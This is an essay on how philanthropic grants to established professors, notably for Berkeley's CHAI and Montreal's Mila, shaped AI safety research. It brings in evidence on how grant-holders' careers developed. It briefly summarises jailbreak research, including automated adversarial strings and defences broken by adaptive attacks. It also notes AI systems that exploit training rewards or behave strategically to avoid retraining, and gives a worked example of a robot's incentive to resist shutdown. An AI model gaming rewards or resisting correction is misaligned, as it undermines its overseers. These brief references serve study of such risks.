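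The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on how close a call was to their earlier work than on the money on offer. Being in the closest 1 per cent raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. If professors behave in the same way, an open call for safety research will mostly attract people whose existing work is nearest to its wording. Many will honestly propose something close to what they would have done anyway.

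Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, and he thought this might more than offset the extra cost of steering them. The fading effect is a more serious problem for the claim that laboratories outlast grants, because it suggests that the typical winner drifts back to earlier interests. However, he followed the scientists who applied, not their students, and a student who learned the topic on the grant could continue working on it for decades at another university.

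*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from publication records. It cites other studies in which targeted funding temporarily moved researchers out of their familiar areas, and its own results suggest that such moves may lead to research with less impact. It therefore supports the sociologist Jochen Gläser's view that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. This advice would have been nearly useless for AI safety in 2015, when so few people worked on it. It is easier to follow now, but it doesn't account for whether those people would have done the same work without the grant.

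### Proposals change more easily than research

Scientists have good reasons to adapt their proposals to funders, and this can change the research itself. For *The art of getting funded* (Laudel, 2006), the sociologist of science Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities whose shrinking budgets had made them depend on outside grants. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and for adapting their research. These strategies differed between the two countries, because the funding conditions did, and between top scientists and the rest. Adapting the research affected its quality and how innovative it was. Laudel thought the findings would hold in other expensive fields that had moved from regular university budgets to outside grants. Machine learning increasingly fits that description because of the cost of computing.

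A later review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023), sorts these responses into four kinds. Researchers can change the environment their resources come from, change how they seek money, change how they use it, or adapt the content of their research. A professor who charges a student working on fog to a safety grant is changing how the money is used, and a funder who looks only for changed content would miss this. Laudel argues that all four responses affect the research in some way, so a grant may alter a laboratory's work even when the professor keeps to the original plan, though not necessarily in the direction the funder wanted.

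*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared the descriptions of projects funded by large European Union and NIH programmes with the papers that came out of them. The funders' strategies clearly showed in the project descriptions but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Relabelling could explain this pattern, but so could researchers honestly promising a new kind of study and then finding that they lacked the patients or the methods for it, and the study points to constraints of that sort. Either way, a funder that judges its influence by reading proposals will overestimate it. The 2015 reviewers had little else to go on except annual reports and early papers.

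### Nanotechnology as a label

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative is a well-known example of how a large new budget can change the words scientists use. President Clinton launched it in 2000 to fund research on matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for it between the 2001 and 2015 financial years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

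By 2003 Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the word "nanotechnology", thought it had become "little more than a marketing term". He complained in *Nano a gigantic label* (2003) that "work that scientists have been doing for decades" was now appearing under the new name. Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) described researchers packaging their ideas to fit the "nano" category as a known trend that had slowed.

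Neither article gives a count of the projects that changed only their names. Drexler also had a stake in the matter. He thought nanotechnology should be built around tiny machines that assemble things molecule by molecule, and the initiative mostly funded other work. Many chemists and materials scientists would have said that their work, not his, was real nanotechnology. The same disagreement could arise in AI safety. Someone who worries about systems that deceive their makers may regard a paper on fog as relabelled, while its author thinks safety means reliability.

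The initiative wasn't a failure by its own standards. Physics Today described huge advances since 2000 in making, studying and using nanomaterials. The initiative's aims were broad enough that relabelled chemistry could serve them. AI safety funders who want to prevent catastrophe have a narrower aim, so they lose more when a field grows mainly by renaming existing work. Their grants have been tiny beside $20.9 billion, which limits the temptation to relabel work, though a professor with few other grants may feel it just as strongly.

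### Talking before paying

Dewey used planning grants to address the problem, such as the $25,000 that Stanford received before its large award. Myers said he knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, since funders almost always expect research and papers in return. Planning grants come close to serving that purpose, though on a very small scale.

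Conversation can also reduce how far a professor has to move from their existing research. An open call describes one topic and leaves applicants to judge how close it is to their work. A programme officer who talks with a professor for several weeks may find a question that both care about and that neither would have proposed alone. In his talk, Dewey said he expected to find such questions in two areas. One was reward learning, in which an AI system learns what people want by interacting with them, because most of what people care about is hard to measure. The other was reliability in unfamiliar situations.

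The professor who agrees most readily with a funder is often one whose plans already match the funder's, and a grant to that professor changes the least. A funder that wants to change what professors work on has to keep talking to those who disagree with it, accept more failures, and probably pay more. Open Philanthropy has not published a comparison of grants that followed a planning grant with grants that did not, so it is unclear whether the talks changed anyone's research or mainly helped the funder choose whom to support.

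The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* argues that flexible grants for building capacity may also let researchers follow promising new directions. It adds that contacts outside the project, at conferences and between laboratories, continually influence what researchers decide to do. This supports Open Philanthropy's preference for giving grantees freedom and bringing them together at workshops. But a professor can use that freedom to continue the same work, so flexible grants suit people who already want to change direction and lack the means.

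### Whether related work counts

All of this matters less if the work professors would do anyway turns out to be useful for safety. Dewey found that researchers disagreed about whether it would. Some believed that alignment problems were so close to the problems of making AI work at all that the field would solve them along the way. Others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach, and most were somewhere in between. If the first group is right, related work counts fully as safety work, but a philanthropist has little reason to fund it because companies and governments will.

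The best test case is adversarial robustness, which Dewey illustrated with a picture of a panda altered to make an AI system misclassify it. He called this a good, simple example of misalignment, though not a complete one. Critics could reply that nobody expects this kind of error to cause a catastrophe.

Chatbots then brought jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. The search was guided by the same kind of information from inside the model that attacks on image classifiers use. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had earlier worked on defending image classifiers, and his skills carried over to a problem that developers of advanced AI now have to take seriously.

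Defences have carried over less well than attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. Carlini and others on the team had broken defences for image classifiers in much the same way years earlier. The older research therefore supplied good methods of attack and a demanding standard of testing, but no dependable defence.

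Even this success doesn't show that a safety funder should have paid for the older work. Dewey described adversarial examples in 2017 as a recent and "really hot topic in machine learning". A professor who took safety money to study them that year would very likely have studied them without it. The work was useful, so a funder who looked back only at usefulness would count the grant as a success, even though it had changed little.

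*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a way to check for part of this problem. It compares a single score for each of many AI models' general capability with the models' results on tests that researchers use to measure safety. On many of the safety tests, more capable models did better. A professor who improves a score on one of those tests may have made the model more capable in general, and the score would probably have risen with the next generation of models anyway. One exception was resistance to jailbreaks, which did not reliably improve with capability. By this standard, robustness against deliberate attack is a better use of safety funding than many topics labelled as safety.

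The check has limits. A test that tracks capability can still measure something that matters, since a more capable model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is safer in that respect. A test may also be poor even if it doesn't track capability. The defences broken in 2025, for example, had good reported scores only because they had been tested against weak attacks. Before renewing a grant, a funder supporting professors in this area could ask for evidence that the result doesn't come automatically with larger models, and for someone outside the laboratory to attack it. Neither request requires the funder to know what the professor would have done without the money.

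## What came of the large grants to established professors

Open Philanthropy's first large university grants went to Stuart Russell, who was already committed to AI safety, and Yoshua Bengio, who was new to it. Some of the students in their laboratories at the time now run laboratories of their own.

### Russell's centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, led by Russell. Open Philanthropy wrote that he seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, so it had no need to change his mind. It hoped a centre would make it easier for other researchers to learn about safety and would establish the subject within machine learning. It had the impression that successful efforts to build academic fields very often included founding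 new centres.

Russell already had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had committed most of this or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. This is unusually direct evidence that the grant made a difference, though it rests on an applicant's account of his own plans. It applies more to the centre than to the ideas behind it. Russell and Anca Dragan, a robotics professor, had taught a course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, and the group's best-known paper appeared that December at NeurIPS, where submissions had closed in May.

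The paper introduced what CHAI now calls assistance games. According to Russell, AI designers ordinarily give a machine a fixed objective. In an assistance game, the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and learns about them from what the person does. Russell and his colleagues used the idea in 2017 to study when a robot would let someone switch it off.

Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. If it acts without asking, the average result is (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the action and lets her switch it off when she dislikes the plan, it gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5, so it does best by letting her control the switch. This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of the result. If it puts the chance of a good result at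 90 per cent, asking raises the average only from 8.4 to 9, and if it is certain, asking gains nothing. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, accepted that a machine wrongly convinced that it knows what people want could still resist being switched off.

Russell wanted assistance games to become the normal way of designing AI, and CHAI sent most of its papers to leading conferences partly for that reason. This has not happened, so a funder who expected AI companies to adopt CHAI's approach would be disappointed. The strongest systems of 2026 are large language models, and their developers cannot prove them safe. Russell (2023) described such networks in *Progress Report* as performing their tasks "according to unknown principles".

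CHAI's research on the weaknesses of existing systems has held up better. In 2020 its researchers showed that a program could defeat apparently strong game-playing agents by behaving in ways that had not come up in their training. Later, CHAI students and former students, working with outside colleagues, found a simple strategy for beating programs that play the board game Go better than any person, though it would not have fooled a human player. These results show that a system can be superhuman on average and still be unreliable, and they apply to today's methods whether or not assistance games succeed.

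When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50 per cent chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that one or more of its technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. Neither condition concerns the quality of the safety research, and one favourable adviser would be enough to meet the second. But the forecast fits the grant's stated purpose, which was mainly to establish an academic centre. The funder was evidently content in January 2021, when it renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, raising the annual amount from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*, the larger grant was to expand CHAI's research and student training.

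### What CHAI's professors worked on

The 2016 grant named seven academics besides Russell as co-investigators or collaborators. Three were at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. If the grant had led all seven to work on safety, that would be strong evidence for funding established professors.

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counts 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but some of them had little to do with severe harm. The report lists four papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One trained AI agents on people's judgements of their behaviour, which bears directly on getting AI to do what people want. Another concerned agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. A third examined why it is hard to measure cause and effect on online platforms. The fourth, by Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley and three colleagues,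 combined several learning programs to improve reinforcement learning. It is good mainstream research, and its main effect is to make AI more capable.

Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, another paper on the list, introduced a test of general knowledge that AI companies used for years to show how capable their new models were. Its first author was Dan Hendrycks, who later helped write the paper on safety tests that mostly track general capability. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the professors who wrote the test with him, was committed to safety too. So a committed group's papers can include work that an outsider would struggle to call safety research.

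CHAI's donors may not have paid for Abbeel's reinforcement learning research, since he probably had other sponsors and the centre lists everything its members publish without showing who paid for each paper. The total of 54 is therefore a poor measure of how much safety research the grant bought. The 2023 report also lists the paper on Go twice, as a conference paper and as a preprint.

The professors' descriptions of themselves support the same conclusion. Of the ten faculty biographies in CHAI's *Our People*, only Russell's and Abbeel's mention AI safety or the long-term future of AI, and Abbeel's lists safety last among many interests. Bart Selman of Cornell mentions sustainability and planning, and Michael Wellman of Michigan mentions electronic markets and game theory. Emma Pierson, who joined later, studies inequality and healthcare. Some entries are years old, and short biographies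 leave a lot out. Dragan's, for example, mentions robots that work around people but not AI safety, yet in 2024 she went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on safety and alignment.

Dragan was an assistant professor in 2016, the most junior of the eight. Her later career is the best evidence that the centre changed the direction of a faculty member other than Russell, though she had taught the course with him before the money arrived. Most of the others seem to have kept their established subjects and contributed when those subjects touched on safety, which may have been what Open Philanthropy expected from collaborators. As far as outsiders can tell, CHAI therefore influenced its students' careers more than its professors' research.

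### Where the students went

CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students by 2020. Its public list of alumni includes 15 people who were doctoral students, with the posts below.

| Destination | Number | Alumni |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profits working on AI safety | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) |
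| Large AI companies | 5 | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| Universities | 3 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) |
| Other companies | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise, a self-driving car company), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Eight of the 15 have jobs that are plainly about AI safety. Shah and Toyer work on safety teams at their companies, five work at non-profits, and Hadfield-Menell's MIT group studies alignment. Gleave founded FAR.AI, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. Probably few academic groups of this size have produced so many leaders in the field.

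Whether Sadigh and Fisac belong with the eight depends on what counts as safety. CHAI judged that 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016, and 12 of Fisac's 21, were directly related to its goals. One of its examples for Sadigh is a paper on reducing congestion on roads that human drivers share with self-driving cars. CHAI regarded this as an early case of many people interacting with many AI systems, which it considered an important source of catastrophic risk. The connection is reasonable, but the narrower definition of safety used here would probably exclude the paper.

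The list is incomplete and partly out of date. It omits Andrea Bajcsy, a graduate who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon according to the 2023 report, and still places Kurutach at Cruise, although General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024. These gaps could change the count by one or two, but hardly the general picture.

It is harder to know how much of this the grant caused. Shah began his doctorate studying programming languages and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. Without a centre at Berkeley, he might have had to change university, finish the thesis he had started, or work on safety in his spare time. CHAI probably made a real difference to him by giving him a place to work, but he was already committed to safety. Sadigh came through another professor's laboratory. Fisac traced his interest to Russell's 2016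 course, which began before the grant.

Several funders can also claim credit for the same people. CHAI's list of papers includes a theorem on power-seeking by Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University and a former intern at the centre. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Turner too. Milli's postdoc after CHAI came with an early-career grant from Open Philanthropy, and one of Russell's current doctoral students holds a Cooperative AI Foundation fellowship. Adding up the successes each funder reports would therefore count some careers two or three times. The overlap suggests that the two strategies work better together than the argument between them implies, since early-career funders need supervisors and Russell's centre provided them.

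The first grant also did not cover the full cost of the students. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2017 that each student cost more than $60,000 a year, so 25 students would cost over $1.5 million a year, well above the $1.1 million a year that the grant provided for all expenses. Other donors, fellowships and government agencies must have paid for some of them.

CHAI's record does support the argument that training students produces future supervisors. Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's students, became an assistant professor at MIT in 2021. CHAI believed he was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. By 2024, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, he was supervising Stephen Casper, a doctoral student working on interpretability, robustness and ways to audit AI systems. Casper was himself mentoring newcomers. That same year, within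 eight years of the first grant, Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell had advised at MIT, started a doctorate at CHAI.

The claim that laboratories outlast grants remains untested at CHAI, because Open Philanthropy's two awards supported it continuously for almost ten years. In 2023 the centre still depended on donations, and it had held its first government-funded workshop only the previous October. Safety did become an established subject at Berkeley. BAIR (2026), which announces the new doctoral graduates of the AI laboratory that houses CHAI, lists safety as one of many subjects, alongside robotics and computer vision. But safety had also become more common elsewhere by 2026, so CHAI deserves only part of the credit.

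### What the Mila grant paid for

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2.4 million over four years to Mila in Montreal. Of this, $1.6 million went to Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 went to McGill professors Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup. This grant is closer than the CHAI grant to the usual idea of paying an established professor to take up a new subject.

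Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives two main reasons for choosing Bengio. Many of the most talented young machine-learning researchers passed through his lab before moving to other universities or companies, so interest in safety might spread with them. He also turned out to share much of the funder's view of AI safety and was keen to take part.

Open Philanthropy thought Mila was already fairly well funded and asked its professors how much more money they could use productively. Bengio said $400,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated would support about six students, and he received the full amount. Pineau and Precup together asked for $200,000 a year and also received all of it. A laboratory that can productively use only a little more money can easily spend it on students it would have hired anyway.

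Open Philanthropy openly accepted part of that risk. Its technical advisers had doubts about some of Bengio's proposed projects, but it left him free to change them and said the grant would be worthwhile even if he did exactly what he had proposed. It planned to talk with him after six months and then every year, and to consider renewal in 2020. It would probably end its support if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising. Bengio therefore had a reason to stay near the funder's interests, but he could still do a good deal of other work.

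The grant page lists no resulting papers, and it is difficult to trace any particular safety research to the money. The best-known safety work from a Mila student in those years is probably a long 2020 report that David Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch of CHAI on how 29 areas of AI research bear on existential risk. But Krueger was already committed to safety when the grant arrived, and there's no public sign that it paid for the report.

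Within months of the award, Pineau was running a new AI laboratory in Montreal for Facebook and Precup was running one for DeepMind, although both kept their positions at McGill. Their students could still use the money, but a funder that wanted the professors' own attention would have had to compete for it with two of the richest companies in the field.

Open Philanthropy later recommended another $2 million over two years for Mila's safety research, according to Good Ventures. By Open Philanthropy's 2017 criteria, further support suggests the funder was reasonably satisfied. But the new grant might equally reflect Bengio's growing importance to the field or hopes for new work, and the brief grant notice doesn't include a reason.

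### Why Bengio changed direction

Given the timing, the 2017 grant seems unlikely to have led directly to Bengio's later work on safety, including LawZero. If it did contribute to that work, it may have been one of the best grants Open Philanthropy ever made.

Bengio was interested in AI safety before he received the grant. In a 2017 forum thread, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled meeting him three years earlier and finding him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue". The commenter thought a Future of Life Institute conference that year had changed his mind. Another said that Krueger, then one of Bengio's doctoral students, ran safety meetings at Mila and had played a significant part in getting him interested. Neither commenter offered evidence, but their recollections are independent of the funder and fit the grant page, where the funder wrote that Bengio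 already shared many of its views when it made the award.

In 2019 Bengio endorsed Russell's book *Human Compatible*, calling it "essential reading if you care about our future", but he continued to work mainly on deep learning. He made safety his main work only in 2023, about two years after the original grant would have run out. He has said that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, persuaded him that human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had thought. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

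On that account, the main cause was progress in AI, which Bengio would have seen with or without a grant. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, became publicly alarmed in the same months. He had been working at Google and didn't need philanthropic funding for his research. Three people can't settle the matter, but Hinton's example shows that a leading researcher could change his mind at that time without a safety grant. Progress alone did not persuade everyone, though, since LeCun saw the same advances and did not share their alarm.

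The grant could still have mattered indirectly. It gave Bengio a reason to discuss safety with Open Philanthropy's advisers over several years, and it paid for students to explore the subject. Already knowing the arguments might have helped him understand sooner than others what ChatGPT implied. However, he had heard the same arguments from Russell and from Krueger, who worked in the same institute. The funder also picked him partly because he already agreed with it, so his existing interest may explain both the grant and his later change of career.

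Even a small effect would matter. If the grant raised the chance of LawZero's C$300 million in government funding by one percentage point, its expected contribution would be about C$3 million, roughly as much as the whole 2017 award. This rough estimate treats government money as if it were useful research, and some of that money might have gone to other safety work anyway. But a funder can't detect an effect that small by studying one man's career, however carefully it examines the dates.

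Krueger's part in the story supports funding committed early-career researchers instead. If the forum account is right, Krueger, then a doctoral student, helped to interest Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, in AI safety. The proposer of the safety scholarships thought students could have this kind of influence, and here it would have cost about as much as one studentship. But Krueger was in Bengio's laboratory because Bengio was a leading researcher in deep learning, so even this case needed both a committed student and an established professor.

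### The 2022 round

In April 2022, after a call for applications, Open Philanthropy announced a group of grants for alignment research on deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put the total at $14,459,002. By May 2025 the total was $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Each version names 24 people, but the later one omits four who were listed without a university and adds four academics. If these 24 were the only recipients, the later total would average about $690,000 each.

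The round funded work on interpretability, measuring risks, better ways of training AI with human feedback, and truthful AI. Recipients ranged from professors with decades of experience to people who had just set up a laboratory.

Michael Wellman, one of the CHAI professors, received his doctorate in 1988 and won funding under the heading of measuring and forecasting risks. His work on automated markets gives him a good understanding of how large numbers of AI agents might interact, which is a real safety question. He was already studying automated markets long before 2022, and CHAI's description of his research still mentions commerce, finance and cyber-security but not AI safety.

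David Bau, a newer professor at Northeastern University, already worked on interpretability when he received his award. Open Philanthropy later gave the university another $562,128 over two years for his research on large language models. He still works on interpretability and leads a project, with money from the US National Science Foundation, that gives academics access to the internals of models too large for most universities to run. The case for funding lasting laboratories depends on other funders covering part of the cost, as the foundation has done here.

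Hadfield-Menell and Krueger were both new professors with a record of concern about advanced AI. Krueger was at Cambridge in 2022 and has since returned to Montreal as an assistant professor and a member of Mila. CHAI lists his aim as reducing the risk that out-of-control AI causes human extinction, and his interests include alignment and policy. These two were the easiest recipients to predict, and they have stayed with the subject. The grants came while they were building their laboratories, so the money could have had a large effect on how many students worked on safety, even if it did not change what the professors wanted to do.

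Samuel Bowman of New York University was further along in his career and had a reputation in language research. Soon after the award he went to Anthropic, where he has led work on alignment. His move helped safety research at a leading company, but the university lost much of the attention of a professor the funder had chosen to support there. Chelsea Finn, a Stanford professor who won her grant under the heading "Other", did not stay as close to safety. In 2024 she co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose AI models for robots, though she may also supervise safety research.

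These few careers are weak evidence for choosing people who were committed beforehand, even though Krueger and Hadfield-Menell have kept most visibly to the funder's original aims. There were 24 recipients, and one who founded an organisation or wrote about extinction is easier to find than a professor who spent the money on ordinary papers. CHAI's 2020 report has the same weakness, since it profiled four former students whom the centre had chosen because it thought they were likely to make substantial contributions.

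Research interests across the field also shifted after 2022. When Open Philanthropy made these awards, using human feedback to train language models was a fairly specialised topic. Eight months later ChatGPT made it one of the most popular in AI, and chatbots' false statements drew many more researchers to truthfulness. A natural-language-processing professor working on either subject in 2026 might well have taken it up without a grant. Comparing the recipients' work before and after the award would therefore overstate the effect of the funding.

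Rejected applicants would make a better comparison. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals, so it should know who narrowly missed out. It could track their papers and students from 2022 and compare them with those of the weakest successful applicants, much as Kyle Myers did with medical researchers. The groups would be small, and one career like Bengio's could dominate the average. But the comparison would still show whether ordinary recipients, those who didn't start a non-profit or appear in the news, spent more of their time on safety than similar professors who were turned down.

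## Whether well-known professors draw others into the field

Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would show what a grant did for its recipients, but it would miss anyone a famous recipient drew into AI safety at no cost to the funder. In the worked example, one such student added half as much useful work as the professor's whole grant produced. Nobody has counted these people, though there are a few documented episodes and some interviews with machine-learning researchers. Economists have measured the influence of eminent scientists much more carefully, but in biology and medicine.

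### Influence after the first grants

In the best-documented case, Stuart Russell urged the US National Science Foundation to include wording like that of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call in a call it was preparing for research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy reported this in 2017 and concluded that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence on what government agencies ask for than it had expected. A government call can reach professors who would never read a philanthropist's announcement, and taxpayers pay for the research. But such a call may still change what researchers propose more than what they study, as the large European and American health programmes did.

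A grant probably didn't produce this influence. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the agency, contacted Russell partly because of the institute's open letter, which people had signed without being paid. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the grant programme played any role. Russell had also co-written the standard AI textbook, so officials had reason to consult him anyway. If the programme did contribute, it was most likely through the text of its call, which gave Russell something to propose.

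The funder also thought that interest in the grants and press coverage of them might have contributed to a programme on "explainable" AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but it had no specific evidence of this.

Open Philanthropy singled out one of the workshops linked to the 2015 grants as good for the field. Jacob Steinhardt ran it at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016. The workshop supports the idea that events at mainstream conferences draw people in, but Steinhardt was then a committed early-career researcher, not yet a professor. Open Philanthropy also thought its own money had probably done little to increase such benefits, because the institute would have run the programme without it.

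### Warnings that nobody paid for

Berger and Oehlsen name Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell as prominent researchers who have moved their work towards AI safety. Hinton and Bengio are the more striking examples because Russell was already committed to safety. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

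No funder paid anyone to sign the statement, but safety grants helped indirectly. The Center for AI Safety published it, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had held an Open Philanthropy doctoral fellowship. That fellowship helped train someone who could ask famous people to sign. A funder who wants more public support from eminent scientists might do better to fund the organiser than to fund the scientists' laboratories.

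It is harder to say how many researchers followed them. ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier and had alarmed Bengio himself, so a student who took up safety in 2024 may have been responding to the professors, the technology or the jobs companies were beginning to offer. Because these influences came at about the same time, a count of new safety researchers can't separate them.

### What researchers say would interest them

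In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

Of the 55 who gave an answer about working on alignment, 13 (24 per cent) were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so the figure for the whole group was probably lower. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or have a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Those who weren't interested often said that they had other priorities and skills, that they were too far from the forefront of such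 research, or that they would want to see examples of the danger in current systems.

The common answers don't include the example of eminent colleagues. This is only weak evidence against the claim that well-known professors draw others into the field, since few people admit to following fashion, and "incentives" could include the approval of a hiring committee. But it suggests that a famous professor would attract more researchers by setting out a problem they could start on than by saying that the subject is important. Many interviewees also assumed that others were already dealing with the risks, and a famous professor's involvement could strengthen that assumption.

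When Gates contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These answers were self-reported, there was no comparison group, and the new action could have been small. Even so, Gates got these results with less than an hour of conversation per person and without Hinton's fame. Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred material aimed at people like them, which other machine-learning researchers tend to write. The speaker needs to know the subject but perhaps does not need to be famous.

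Opinion has shifted since 2017. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and roughly 40 per cent or more, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. There are also more of the examples that sceptics wanted. Berger and Oehlsen mention AI systems that exploit flaws in their training rewards and others that behave strategically to avoid retraining. Professors' endorsements are therefore less necessary than they were in 2017 to persuade others to take the risk seriously, although researchers can worry about a risk without changing what they work on.

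### What colleagues lose when a star dies

People who work with eminent scientists often publish more than their peers, but this doesn't prove that the eminent scientists helped them, because able people seek one another out. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active, since a sudden death ends a collaboration for reasons unrelated to how well it was going. They matched each of these scientists' co-authors with a similar co-author of a leading scientist who had not died, then compared how the two groups' output changed.

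After a star died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The average star had 47 co-authors in the data, so each death reduced output by about as much as if two to four of them had stopped publishing.

The loss seems to have come from no longer having the star's ideas. Co-authors whose topics were close to the star's lost more than those who worked further away, while co-authors whose star was well connected at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lost no more than the rest. If the same holds in AI safety, a professor who thinks hard about the problem will help colleagues much more than one who accepts a grant but leaves the work to students. However, the study covered colleagues with faculty posts, not the doctoral students whom safety funders most hope to attract.

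### Outsiders who stay away

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, extended the method to 452 star scientists who had died and to scientists who had never worked with them. It used an algorithm to group papers into narrow subfields by wording and keywords, then compared the subfields of stars who had died with similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

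After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years the increase had offset the decline. The extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. They addressed the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on newer work from outside it.

Most of the people who wrote these papers were outsiders who had done little in the subfield while the star was alive. The stars had hardly used formal power to keep them out, since only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in their last five years and another three had edited journals. The increase was largest where the star had been most accomplished, and Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

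Both findings can be true, but together they make a famous professor's overall influence much harder to estimate. Collaborators gain ideas and are easy to identify because they publish with the professor. Researchers who would have brought different ideas work on something else, and they do not appear in annual reports to funders. A funder that counts only the students and colleagues a professor attracts will overestimate the professor's effect on the field.

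The drop of 20.7 per cent is also far larger than the 5 to 8 per cent fall in co-authors' total output found in the earlier study. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that many collaborators moved to other topics once the star was gone. Professors therefore seem to keep people working on a subject, and that influence may weaken when a professor leaves for a company, as some safety grantees have.

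Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where scientists work together differently. AI safety in 2016 was different. Outsiders stayed out because they thought it odd or had never heard of it, and there was no dominant figure to challenge. Eminent researchers are more plausibly a deterrent now, in areas such as mechanistic interpretability where a few people are very well known. A funder might therefore want an eminent professor to help open a topic and several rival groups to work on it afterwards.

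The newcomers in the study did not publish more in total. They moved from other work into the subfield of the star scientist who had died, so that subfield gained better papers while other areas lost some. A safety funder would mind this loss less than most funders would, because it wants researchers to leave other subjects for safety.

### Hiring a star

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, found no overall rise in the productivity of existing staff when a university hired a star in evolutionary biology. Colleagues working on subjects related to the star's produced more, but those on unrelated subjects produced less.

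The benefit came mainly from later recruits. Quartz, reporting on an earlier version of the research, found that the quality of people in the department, measured by citations to their work, rose by 68 per cent. The two press accounts of that version disagree about the gain in output. Business Insider's *Here's Why Hiring A Star Performer Lifts Up An Entire Organization* reports that output at the 255 departments studied rose by 54 per cent after a star arrived, or 48 per cent without the star's own papers. Quartz puts the increase without the star's papers at 26 per cent. Even the smaller figure is large, but a department that can attract a star may already be improving, a difficulty that McHale et al. also acknowledge in a later study of star arrivals.

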